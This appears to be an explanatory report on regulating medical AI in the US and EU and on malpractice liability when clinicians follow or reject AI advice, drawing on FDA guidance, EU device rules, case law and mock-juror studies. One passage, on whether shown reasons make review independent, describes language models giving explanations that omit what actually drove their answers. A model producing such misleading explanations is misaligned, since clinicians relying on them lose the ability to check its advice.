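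Criterion 4 is harder to meet because the doctor should be able to tell whether the data behind the tool represent her patients. Many developers build medical products on another company's model, and Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that they may not know how that company trained it. A tool that lists several possible diagnoses for a clinic patient, with sources, has a reasonable claim to the exemption. In an emergency department, the same tool would often not qualify because it would support urgent decisions. If it advises patients directly, it fails criterion 3, because the exemption covers only recommendations to professionals.

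The US health secretary can issue an order, after notice and comment, that brings an exempt type of software back under device law if the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### Rule 11 in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no comparable exemption for advice that a clinician can check. In *Snitem* (C‑329/16, 2017), a case under the earlier directive, the Court of Justice held that software which uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions is a medical device. An alert that is unregulated in the United States can therefore need an independent assessment in the EU.

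Rule 11 of the regulation classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It moves to class IIb if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. The rule treats software that monitors vital signs separately and leaves other software in class I. Usually, only software above class I needs the independent assessment that triggers the AI Act's high-risk rules.

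On this wording, the bleed detector looks like class III, because a patient can die of a missed bleed. The EU's official guidance on software gives a similar example, image analysis that diagnoses acute stroke for treatment decisions. But almost any diagnostic error could kill somebody, and the rule does not specify how likely the death must be. The guidance reduces this problem with a table that generally puts software in a lower class if it only informs a decision. A developer could argue for a lower class by presenting the detector as a way to sort the radiologist's queue.

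The Commission's 2025 proposal to revise device law would also reword rule 11, so these classes may change. Severity of harm still seems a better starting point for language models than the US criteria, because it does not depend on whether the explanation on the screen is true. The drawback is that simple tools whose reasons any doctor can check also need an assessment.

### What an intended-use statement does

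An intended-use statement describes what a product is for, who should use it and on which patients. The developer writes it, but the FDA can also consider the product's design and how the company sells it when determining intended use. EU law takes account of promotional material as well as the label and instructions.

For the bleed detector, a statement might specify that the software flags suspected bleeds to help prioritise adult head scans, and that a radiologist must read every scan. This determines what the developer has to prove. It might show that flagged patients get a reading sooner without ever showing that a scan with no flag is safe to leave unread. A hospital that used the detector to send out "no bleed" reports would be relying on a claim that the developer had not made and the regulator had not assessed. (The FDA has authorised some devices to act without a clinician's approval,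 but on the basis of different claims.)

The wording "not a substitute for clinical judgment" can help a developer meet criteria 3 and 4, which depend partly on the developer's intent, but it is not enough by itself. Several of the FDA's examples under the single-recommendation policy include output that a clinician should review, revise and finalise, and any company can put that on a label. The FDA also gives the example of a tool that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The developer identifies the intended users and patients, and the use is not urgent, but the tool is still a device because the clinician cannot see which data it considered, whether the results apply to her patients or which variables influenced the recommendation.

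The same words also assign the final decision to the clinician, who probably had no part in writing them. If the radiologist misses a bleed that the detector failed to flag, the developer can point out that its instructions told her to read the scan herself. That may help the developer in court, and a product that leaves more to the clinician may face lighter regulation. Developers therefore have two reasons to emphasise her judgment, whether or not the product gives her much information to base it on.

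A developer can also disclaim medical use. A general chatbot sold for writing and research may stay outside device law even if doctors ask it about their patients every day. Those doctors then have no regulator's review of the chatbot and no description of the patients it was tested on.

### Whether showing reasons makes review independent

Criterion 4 assumes that a clinician who can see the basis for a recommendation can judge it for herself. This is true for the drug-interaction alert, because the reason on the screen is the rule that triggered the warning. But a language model's explanation is itself generated text, which may not describe how the model reached its answer.

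In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their explanations rarely mentioned the pattern. Those models are old now, but a newer model's fluent explanation still doesn't prove how it reached its answer.

In a clinic, the hidden influence on a model's answer might be another person's opinion. Suppose a model suggests a blood clot in the lung and cites the patient's fast pulse, chest pain and recent long flight, but a nurse's remark in the record that she suspected a clot actually decided the answer. The doctor sees three findings that fit and thinks she has a second opinion, when the model has only repeated the nurse's.

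Defenders of the criterion could reply, as medical regulators do, that the doctor only needs to check the output against the patient. A colleague's stated reasons may not be their real ones either, but the doctor can still check the pulse, ask about the flight and decide whether these findings justify a scan. If "basis" means the evidence for the recommendation, an explanation can be useful even when it is wrong about how the model works.

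This reply is right about the evidence the model presents, but an explanation can also leave things out. If the record shows that the patient has had the same pain for ten years and the model omits this, the doctor can find it only by reading the record herself, which is much of the work the software was supposed to save. The FDA recommends that the inputs include all material information, but complete inputs do not guarantee a balanced explanation.

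The FDA also seems to want more than supporting evidence, since the mammogram tool failed partly because it did not reveal the key variables behind its advice. A developer could have a language model list its key variables and present that list as the missing information, but nobody could tell from the list alone whether those variables had influenced the answer. The guidance contains no test of this, only a note that developers may sometimes need usability testing. For language models, a more convincing requirement would be evidence that clinicians who see the explanations reject the wrong suggestions.

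### The FDA's consultation on generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The web page introducing it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is not guidance, changes no policy and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

The paper proposes assessing risk on two axes. The first is what the software does, which ranges from giving general information to directing someone's action to acting with or without supervision. The second is how much harm could result if a user relies on a wrong output, which is close to rule 11. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that helps developers get devices authorised, repeats some of the paper's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone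 cream for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high, even though both only provide information.

The FDA would judge how far an output directs action by the output's substance. According to Hall Render, adding "talk to your doctor" might not make an instruction less directive. If the agency applied the same reasoning to tools for clinicians, the disclaimer "not a substitute for clinical judgment" would be less useful to developers.

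Developers might have to test a device before sale somewhat as medical schools examine students, first on standard tasks and then in realistic clinical conditions. The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, partly because early studies can bankrupt small companies. Clinicians and patients would then be the first to encounter more of the errors, so it matters who has to do the monitoring.

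Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to check "black box" systems for flaws, because hospitals have trouble finding them, as Bettelheim (2026) reported in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that care provider groups have pressed the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the agency to keep its current approaches and avoid monitoring duties that ignore a product's actual risk. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports a framework with two axes but wants it to exclude software that is not legally a device.

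The hospitals' requests partly conflict. Five days before the discussion paper came out, the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026) asked the FDA to make its leniency towards single-recommendation software permanent. It also asked, in the same letter, for risk-based standards, aimed at vendors and developers, for evaluating AI devices after deployment. Software that the FDA stops treating as a device would fall outside those standards, and hospitals would have to monitor it themselves or negotiate monitoring with the vendor.

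It is also unclear how many products a new framework would cover at first. MedTech Dive reported in September that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics points to UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for conversation but a fixed protocol underneath. Most language models that clinicians use are probably exempt or sold for general purposes, and the discussion paper does not change the four criteria.

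The comment period closed on October 19, 2026, with more than 500 submissions, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Bettelheim reported in mid-November that the FDA was still weighing whether it needed a new framework. The law firm Covington (2026) thinks formal guidance could be several steps away. The FDA took almost five years to finalize its decision support guidance, which it first drafted in December 2017 and completed in 2022. The agency may move faster this time, but it has not yet published a draft.

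## How negligence law judges following or rejecting AI advice

A negligence claim starts when a harmed patient sues for compensation, whatever a device regulator decided beforehand. Courts have decided very little about clinicians who follow or reject AI advice. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service (NHS) in England, says in its *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* that no case has yet clarified the standard of care for treatment with AI tools. That may soon change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites a September opinion article by Sokol, which reported that NHS Resolution had received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Until judges rule on such claims, lawyers have to reason from older rules, and researchers have been asking members of the public how they would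 apply those rules.

### What the patient has to prove

A malpractice claim has four elements: the clinician owed the patient a duty of care, she breached it by falling below the standard of care, the patient suffered harm, and the breach caused that harm. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the common framework in the United States and Germany. In both countries, the patient generally has to prove these elements. English law is much the same.

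Suppose the radiologist in the night case rejected the flag and reported no bleed, and the patient went home and suffered brain damage. Duty and harm are easy to prove because she took on reading the scan and the damage is plain.

Breach is harder to prove, because competent radiologists miss some bleeds. The patient could argue that any competent radiologist would have seen this one, which doesn't depend on the AI. Or the patient could argue that a competent radiologist with a flag on her screen would have gone back to the marked region, asked a colleague or ordered a repeat scan. The flag matters a great deal to this second argument, because the standard of care depends on the circumstances, including the flag. The flag may also be easy to find years later. Some institutions keep a permanent record of AI findings with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, a paper on stress in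 the profession.

The patient must also show that proper care would probably have prevented the harm. If the bleed was too faint for anyone to see, a second look at the scan would not have helped, although a repeat scan a few hours later might have. If prompt surgery saves only 40% of such patients, the claim fails under the ordinary rule, because the patient would more likely than not have suffered the harm anyway. Some American states compensate patients for losing that 40% chance, but English courts have so far refused to do so in medical cases.

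Most of the legal risk comes from bleeds that a radiologist misses. Few people sue over a needless repeat scan after software wrongly flags a bleed, though a stroke patient might sue if the error kept them from getting a clot-dissolving drug.

### The eight cases of Price, Gerke and Cohen

In 2019 the law professors Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen published an analysis in the medical journal JAMA that most later work on the subject starts from. In their example, an AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or an unusual one for a woman with ovarian cancer. The recommendation is right or wrong, and the doctor follows or rejects it, which makes eight cases. Price, Gerke and Cohen assume that a doctor who rejects one dose gives the other, and that the wrong dose harms the patient.

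| Case | AI recommends | The advice is | The doctor | Patient receives | Result | Liability likely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard dose | Right | Follows | Standard dose | Does well | No |
| 2 | Standard dose | Right | Rejects | Unusual dose | Harm | Yes |
| 3 | Standard dose | Wrong | Follows | Standard dose | Harm | No |
| 4 | Standard dose | Wrong | Rejects | Unusual dose | Does well | No |
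| 5 | Unusual dose | Right | Follows | Unusual dose | Does well | No |
| 6 | Unusual dose | Right | Rejects | Standard dose | Harm | No |
| 7 | Unusual dose | Wrong | Follows | Unusual dose | Harm | Yes |
| 8 | Unusual dose | Wrong | Rejects | Standard dose | Does well | No |

In four of the cases, the doctor is not liable because the patient did well and has nothing to claim for. In the other four, the doctor is liable if she gave the unusual dose and not liable if she gave the standard one. The AI's advice does not change the result, which depends only on what the patient received and how the patient fared.

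This gives doctors an incentive to choose standard care even when the AI's advice is better. Suppose that when the AI recommends an unusual dose, it is right for nine patients out of ten. Always following it would harm one patient in ten, who would have a good negligence claim. If doctors always gave the standard dose instead, they would harm the other nine, but none of them would have a good claim. Real treatments are rarely so clear-cut, but doctors have the same incentive whenever the AI uses relevant information that the guidelines lack.

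Price and colleagues concluded that a doctor worried about liability is safest using medical AI as a "confirmatory tool" to support decisions she would have made anyway, as quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. They regretted that this gives up much of what the software could add. Gerke repeated the advice in October 2025 but thought that jurors might come to see AI use as the reasonable choice (Medical Economics, 2025).

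Two cells in the table could change as AI becomes more common. If enough doctors follow the AI's unusual doses, that becomes accepted practice, and the doctor in case 7 has a defence. If almost all of them do, the doctor in case 6, who ignored correct advice, may be liable. In a passage that HealthExec quotes, Price and colleagues expected case 7 to change well before case 6. This is because many American courts protect a doctor who follows a respectable minority of the profession. Early adopters are therefore protected once such a minority uses the AI, while doctors who reject its advice stay protected until very few others still do.

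The grid works best for treatments, where a guideline can specify the standard dose. It fits the CT scan poorly because no guideline specifies whether this patient's head contains a bleed, so a flag is neither standard nor unusual advice. But the profession can standardise how a radiologist reads a scan and what she does about a flag she disagrees with. If radiologists generally go back to the marked region before dismissing a flag, that is the standard, and case 6 does not protect a radiologist who skips this step. If she looks again carefully and still sees nothing, she has probably given standard care, even though the software was right.

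### The English tests

English judges rely on two older cases. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy given without a muscle relaxant. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use relaxants. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors skilled in that field accepts as proper, even if others would have acted differently. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that expert opinion supporting a practice must have a logical basis. A judge can therefore reject a common practice if nobody can give a sensible account of its risks and benefits, though this should be rare.

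The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers chaired by one of England's most senior judges, published a statement on liability for AI in July 2026. The statement is not binding, but the Taskforce says English judges have directly adopted its earlier statements on other technologies, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*. The Taskforce sees no need for new legislation. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that existing principles of contract and tort will apply in most cases, and Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that *Bolam* still governs clinical negligence.

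Under *Bolam*, the doctor in case 7, who followed the AI's unusual dose, needs experts to testify that a responsible body of cancer specialists would have done the same, even if that body is a minority. The doctor in case 6 is safer still, since many specialists would presumably defend the standard dose.

*Bolitho* matters more to the radiologist who signs "no bleed" reports without opening the images. Even if half of all radiologists did this, a judge could ask why it was safe. The best answer would be good evidence that the software misses fewer bleeds than people do. That might persuade a judge one day, but not easily if the developer instructs radiologists to read every scan.

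According to NHS Resolution, the questions in dispute may include whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately or failed to apply her own judgment, whether she used it in line with guidance, training and its regulatory approval, and whether she disregarded known limitations. It compares an AI output with any other test result, which a clinician should check before acting on it. The comparison is only partly helpful, because doctors act on most blood results without repeating them. They can do this because a laboratory has already measured how reliable the machine is. A radiologist is much better placed to answer these questions if her hospital has done the same for its AI bleed detector.

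### German treatment contracts and the burden of proof

German law starts from the contract between patient and provider. Section 630a of the Civil Code requires treatment to meet the generally recognised professional standards at the time, unless the parties agree otherwise. A hospital patient's contract is usually with the hospital, and the employed radiologist is liable in tort, where the courts apply essentially the same standard.

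The words "unless the parties agree otherwise" give doctors a way to avoid liability in case 7 that the American grid lacks. A cancer specialist who wants to follow the AI's unusual dose can explain to the patient that it departs from standard care and get her agreement. The doctor must still carry out the treatment carefully, and an agreement that the patient didn't understand would offer little protection. This option isn't available when the patient can't agree, as with an unconscious patient who may have a brain bleed.

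German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides whether there was a breach, as Tacconelli and colleagues explain. In an American trial each side hires its own experts, and lay jurors choose between them.

The patient generally has to prove both the error and its consequences, but several presumptions in section 630h help. If the doctor did not record an important measure that belonged in the notes, the court presumes that she did not take it. If she made a gross error of a kind that could cause the injury, the court presumes that it did unless she proves otherwise. The same presumption can apply when a doctor failed to obtain a medically necessary finding, if the patient shows that the finding would probably have called for action and that taking no action would have been a gross error.

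The last of these could decide the night case. German courts are fairly lenient with a doctor who looks at an image and misinterprets it, so the radiologist who studied the scan and saw no bleed is in a reasonable position. But if the expert testifies that the flag, together with the patient's symptoms, made a repeat scan necessary, her mistake looks like a failure to obtain a finding. A repeat scan would probably have shown the bleed, and ignoring a visible bleed would be a gross error, so she would have to prove that prompt treatment would not have helped, which is often impossible. In England, the patient would still have to prove that prompt treatment would have helped.

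So an AI flag may create more legal risk for a German radiologist than for an English one, even though the standard of care is similar. The patient's lawyer can use the flag to argue that more investigation was necessary, and in Germany that argument could shift the burden of proof.

### When leaving AI out could be negligent

A patient could also complain that a clinician had no AI advice. The classic authority is the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges along the Atlantic coast when a storm sank the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed weather reports that would have led them to seek shelter. Hardly any tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held these owners liable because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

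In medicine, this would mean a radiologist couldn't defend herself by pointing out that most of her colleagues also work without a bleed detector. The argument has some force, because patients shouldn't have to wait for the profession to get used to a cheap tool that finds bleeds people miss, and a rule that protects whatever doctors currently do gives them little reason to change. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce accepts that a professional can be liable for not using AI. The test, as quoted by Legal Futures, is whether a reasonable professional of comparable rank and specialism should have used AI in that context, and the answer depends on professional guidance and expert evidence. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* warns on this basis that avoiding AI may in some cases be legally dangerous.

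There are good reasons for courts to be slower with AI than Hand was with radios. Courts have traditionally let the medical profession set its own standard, which they did not do for tugboat owners. The best-known exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which the Supreme Court of Washington held eye doctors liable for not testing a woman in her early thirties for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people that young. The test was simple, cheap and harmless, and few courts have followed the decision. (American courts have, however, been moving from custom towards what a reasonable doctor would do, which makes *Hooper* easier to apply.)

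A radio was also easier to judge. It received the same forecast on every tug, and listening took a few minutes. A bleed detector produces false alarms that somebody has to check, and its accuracy at one hospital doesn't guarantee its accuracy at another. A court would need evidence that patients do better when clinicians have the tool, not just that the tool is accurate. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau added in 2019 that liability could push doctors to defer to AI, which would hasten the loss of skill that WHO fears.

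*Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that using AI is not yet customary and that failing to use it is not yet negligent. As an example of how this might change, the radiologist Saurabh Jha told MDedge that if AI became part of the standard of care for detecting pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), a doctor who didn't use it and missed one could be at legal risk.

A duty to use AI is most likely to arise first for a narrow task like Jha's, probably after a professional body has recommended the tool and most departments have bought it. A clinician would be most exposed to liability if her hospital already had the software and she switched it off. If the hospital never bought it, she could hardly have breached a duty to use it, and the complaint would be about the hospital's decision.

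### Mock jurors on the chemotherapy case

Price and colleagues described what the law would probably require, but American jurors, who decide many of these cases, may judge them differently. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this in March 2020 with the same ovarian cancer example. They randomly assigned American adults to read one of four short scenarios, all of which ended in harm, and asked to what extent a reasonable physician could have made the same decision as the doctor. They excluded about a third of those who finished, mostly for failing comprehension checks, which left 1,356 participants.

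Tacconelli and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the first study, repeated it in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 doctors at four German university hospitals. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 (least reasonable) to 7. Its case numbers match those in the grid.

| What the doctor did | Liable on the grid? | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
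|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed standard advice (case 3) | No | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected standard advice (case 2) | Yes | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Followed unusual advice (case 7) | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected unusual advice (case 6) | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Participants agreed with the grid about standard advice, rating following it most reasonable and rejecting it least reasonable. On the grid, a doctor who rejects unusual advice is safe and one who follows it is liable, but in 2020 Americans rated following it slightly *more* reasonable than rejecting it. In the later study, the two ratings did not differ significantly in any group. Tobia and colleagues concluded that people give weight both to standard care and to the AI's advice. A doctor who rejects unusual advice therefore can't count on standard care to protect her.

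The German doctors' ratings may matter most for German law, because courts there rely on medical experts. The doctors were more lenient overall, and they rated following unusual advice as highly as following standard advice. But they were hospital doctors who volunteered for a survey, whereas a court's expert would have the patient's full file and more specialised knowledge.

Every scenario in the study ended in harm, so the AI's advice was always wrong when the doctor followed it and right when the doctor rejected it. Participants may have been judging with hindsight, punishing doctors for ignoring a warning that proved correct. A real jury would have the same hindsight, so this hardly undermines the finding as a forecast of verdicts, but it does make the finding a poor guide to whether people want doctors to defer to AI in general.

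Among Americans, the penalty for rejecting standard advice also shrank, from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. Differences in recruitment and screening could explain some of the drop.

### Mock jurors on the missed bleed

An experiment by Bernstein, Baird and colleagues, published in NEJM AI in 2025, closely resembles the night case. The participants were adults living in the United States, of whom 652 read a short account of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and 682 read one about a missed lung cancer after which the patient died. Each answered one question, quoted in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Cheng and Shroff, 2025) as "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" A "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff.

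The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes the versions and the results.

| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the plaintiff: bleed | Sided with the plaintiff: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its clean results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
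| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist missed the abnormality in every version, but when the AI correctly flagged it, the share of participants siding with the plaintiff rose by about 17 percentage points in the bleed case and 13 or 14 in the cancer case. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty" in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. When the AI also missed the abnormality, the share siding with the plaintiff was not significantly lower than when no AI was used.

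Telling participants that half of the AI's flags are false removed the penalty in the bleed case. It had much less effect in the cancer case, perhaps because the patient had died. Only about one in six flags from the detector in the earlier example was right, so the defence could have cited an even higher rate of false flags.

The researchers suggest that error rates help because they remind people that AI is imperfect. That explains the effect of the 50% figure better than the effect of the 1% figure, which makes the AI sound very reliable. Participants who heard the 1% figure may have reasoned that a bleed missed by such a good system must have been hard to see. They may also have overestimated the system. If only 2% of scans contain a bleed, software that called every scan clean would be wrong about just 2% of its clean results, so a rate of 1% is a modest achievement. An expert witness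 for the patient could explain this, which might reduce the radiologist's advantage.

In March 2026 the same group published a second experiment, in Nature Health, on whether how the radiologist works changes the result. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case of a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. The radiologist reported no bleed although the AI had flagged the scan, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding much worse. In one version she read the scan once, knowing about the flag. In the other she read it before and after seeing the AI's result, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times.

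Among participants told of a single reading, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the plaintiff, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) among those told of two readings. The second figure is close to the level without AI in the earlier experiment. Participants were about 41% more likely to side against the radiologist who read once, which Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* rounds up to "almost 50%".

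The second reading did not help this patient, but it made the radiologist seem more careful. Since breach depends on care and not on results, the participants had some basis for their judgment. The experiment did not test whether reading twice catches more bleeds, nor did it include a case where the AI also missed the bleed.

### From vignettes to verdicts

These participants read a few paragraphs online, while real jurors see the scan, hear from the patient, and listen to experts from both sides who disagree about whether the bleed was visible. Tobia and colleagues note that opposing experts could change the effect of AI advice. An expert who showed the jury how faint the bleed was might help the radiologist's defense more than any error rate would.

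The percentages also don't measure a doctor's chance of losing a real case. In the bleed experiment, 56% of participants sided with the plaintiff even without AI, whereas American doctors win most malpractice trials that reach a verdict. The short scenarios probably make the plaintiff's case look stronger than it usually is. The differences between versions are more reliable than the percentages themselves, because participants read nearly identical accounts.

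Jurors have to reach a verdict together, which can magnify differences between individual judgments. If juries of 12 were drawn at random from these participants, at least seven jurors would initially side with the plaintiff in about 56% of juries when no AI was used, and in about 92% when the AI had correctly flagged the case. Juries often reach the verdict that most jurors favored at first, so the penalty could be larger in court than in the survey. But discussion could reduce it if a juror who knows that such software raises many false alarms explains this to the others. The participants didn't deliberate, so the experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

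The scenarios also leave out causation. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that it was not in dispute, and Bernstein and colleagues asked only about the duty of care. In court, a radiologist found to have breached that duty could still win by showing that earlier treatment would have made no difference.

Most claims settle before a jury hears them, but mock-jury experiments are still useful because lawyers base settlements on what they expect a jury to do. The AI penalty could already be raising settlements without leaving any public record. In England, judges decide these cases without a jury, so the experiments are a much weaker guide there.

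### The incentive to order another scan

A radiologist who learns of these results has a reason to avoid disagreeing with the AI's flags. Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, told Penn State that if you disagree with AI and are wrong, "this will be used against you". The radiologist can protect herself most easily by ordering a repeat scan, which costs her almost nothing, while the patient bears the anxiety and somebody else pays. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), Bernstein warns that this could lead to more defensive medicine, meaning tests that doctors order mainly to protect themselves. Fear of a lawsuit was already a source of stress for over 52% of breast-imaging specialists in a survey that *Radiologist burnout* cites.

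Some extra scans are medically justified rather than defensive. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 117 of 1,000 scans, and 19 of those flags were right. Suppose the radiologist would have found 17 of the 19 bleeds by herself. If she orders repeat scans for the other 100 flags, she may find two more bleeds and put 98 patients through a scan they didn't need. Fifty scans for each extra bleed could well be good medicine, given the harm a missed bleed can do, but 5,000 would not be. Her legal incentive, however, hardly depends on this number. If she dismisses a flag and the bleed is real, she faces the same lawsuit whether such flags are right once in 50 times or once in 5,000, unless the jury hears the error rate.

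Hospitals could reduce the pressure by measuring their detector's error rate on their own patients and keeping the figures available for a legal defence. Clinicians can help themselves by recording why they disagreed with the AI. NHS Resolution advises them to document their reasons for following or overriding AI recommendations, whereas the FSMB advises documenting reasons only for an override. A note such as "No bleed at the marked site, bright line is a normal vein" would take her ten seconds to write and would show a court that she had looked. Reading every scan twice would also protect her if the Nature Health result holds up in court, but Bettelheim notes that it would be difficult to find the time.

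Participants in such studies also consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, according to Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim. In an article ten days earlier, Bettelheim reported that the developer in *Sampson v. HeartWise*, an Alabama case over heart-screening software, escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

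In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. Such a law could help the doctor in case 7, who followed bad advice. It would probably not help the radiologist who rejected a correct flag, because the software didn't injure her patient. It could even increase the pressure on her to follow the software, since the law would protect her only when she did.

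## When hospitals and developers share the liability

A patient harmed by a missed brain bleed can sue the radiologist, the hospital and the developer of the AI bleed detector. The hospital and the developer usually have more money than the radiologist, and either may have made the mistake that led to the radiologist's error. Both can argue in their defence that the radiologist was supposed to catch the bleed.

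### Claims against the hospital

Under vicarious liability, an employer must generally compensate people harmed by its employees' negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If the hospital employs the radiologist and the radiologist was negligent, the hospital is liable too, and it or its insurer often pays. Many American radiologists work for separate companies that contract with hospitals, so a hospital may deny responsibility for them. Courts in many states still hold the hospital liable if the patient reasonably believed that the radiologist worked for the hospital. That belief is hard to dispute when the patient arrived by ambulance and a radiologist they had never met read the scan from home.

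Vicarious liability requires a negligent employee, so it doesn't help a patient whose bleed was too faint for any radiologist to see. It is also hard to apply when the hospital lets software send "no bleed" reports overnight, because no employee read the scan and the software is not an employee. The patient then has to show that the hospital itself was negligent.

In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a hospital must keep its equipment safe and adequate, choose competent doctors, oversee the people who practise medicine there, and adopt and enforce rules that ensure good care. Some other states recognise similar duties. These duties extend fairly easily to AI. A hospital could breach them by running a detector on children's scans when the developer tested it only on adults, by ignoring a jump in false positives after a scanner upgrade, or by giving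 its radiologists only forty seconds to read each scan.

Under *Thompson*, the patient must also show that the hospital knew or should have known about the problem. A hospital that never measures its detector's errors can truthfully say it didn't know about them. The "should have known" standard is meant to defeat this excuse, but it does so only if the court thinks a reasonable hospital would have measured the errors. In the EU, the AI Act's duty on deployers to monitor high-risk systems would make this much easier to argue, if that duty ever applies to medical devices.

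### Claims against the developer

American product liability law recognises defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. Manufacturing defects rarely matter for software, since every copy is the same. In a design claim, a patient might argue that the developer set the threshold for a flag too high. In many states the patient must also show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm, which is expensive because it takes an expert in machine learning and access to the developer's test data. A warning claim is often simpler. If the developer knew that the detector misses thin bleeds along the skull and didn't tell its users, the patient can point to that omission.

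The developer may reply that software isn't a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. The court suggested in passing that software that fails to do its job might be one, and American courts have disagreed about this ever since. A detector built into a CT scanner is easier to treat as a product than one a hospital uses through an online subscription.

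FDA authorisation usually doesn't protect the developer from state claims. The US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal law blocks most such claims over devices that went through the FDA's strictest review. But most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, and the Court allowed claims over a device cleared that way in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996).

A patient can also sue over what the developer claimed about its software. Such a suit doesn't depend on whether the law treats software as a product, but the patient has to show that somebody relied on a false claim and that harm followed.

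### Three ways to send the liability back

The *learned-intermediary doctrine* comes from cases about prescription drugs. A manufacturer normally has to warn the people its product might hurt, but a drug company can meet this duty by warning the doctor, who understands the risks and passes on what the patient needs to know. Courts have extended the doctrine to medical devices. A detector's developer would argue that it warned the radiologist about thin bleeds, and that she was responsible for what happened next.

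The learned intermediary doctrine protects a developer only if its warning was adequate. It is mainly a defense against failure-to-warn claims and doesn't excuse a bad design. It also assumes that the doctor learned about the product and then chose it for this patient. A radiologist whose hospital switched the detector on for every scan may never have seen the manual, and nobody can explain to her why the software cleared this scan. A court might reasonably decide that she didn't know enough about the product to count as a learned intermediary.

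A *superseding cause* is a later event so independent or extraordinary that the law no longer treats the defendant's mistake as a legal cause of the harm. Suppose the detector wrongly cleared the scan and the radiologist then missed the bleed too. The developer could argue that her failure to override the software, rather than the software's error, legally caused the harm. In most American states, another person's negligence is not a superseding cause if it was foreseeable. A developer that sells a tool for finding bleeds should expect people to trust its clean results, and the FDA has explicitly warned about automation bias in its guidance. The developer's defence is stronger if the radiologist signed off without opening the images, against clear instructions.

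Contracts mostly decide who pays in the end, because the patient hasn't signed one with the developer. Suppose a court awards a patient $2 million and finds the developer 60% at fault and the hospital 40%. The developer owes $1.2 million, but if the hospital agreed to indemnify it (cover its losses), the hospital ends up paying the full $2 million. Hospitals can ask developers to indemnify them instead, but ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* warns that AI vendors may resist broad indemnities. A doctor who owns a small practice and clicks through the standard terms is in the worst position, because she has little bargaining power and may be taking on the risk herself.

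### Sampson v. HeartWise

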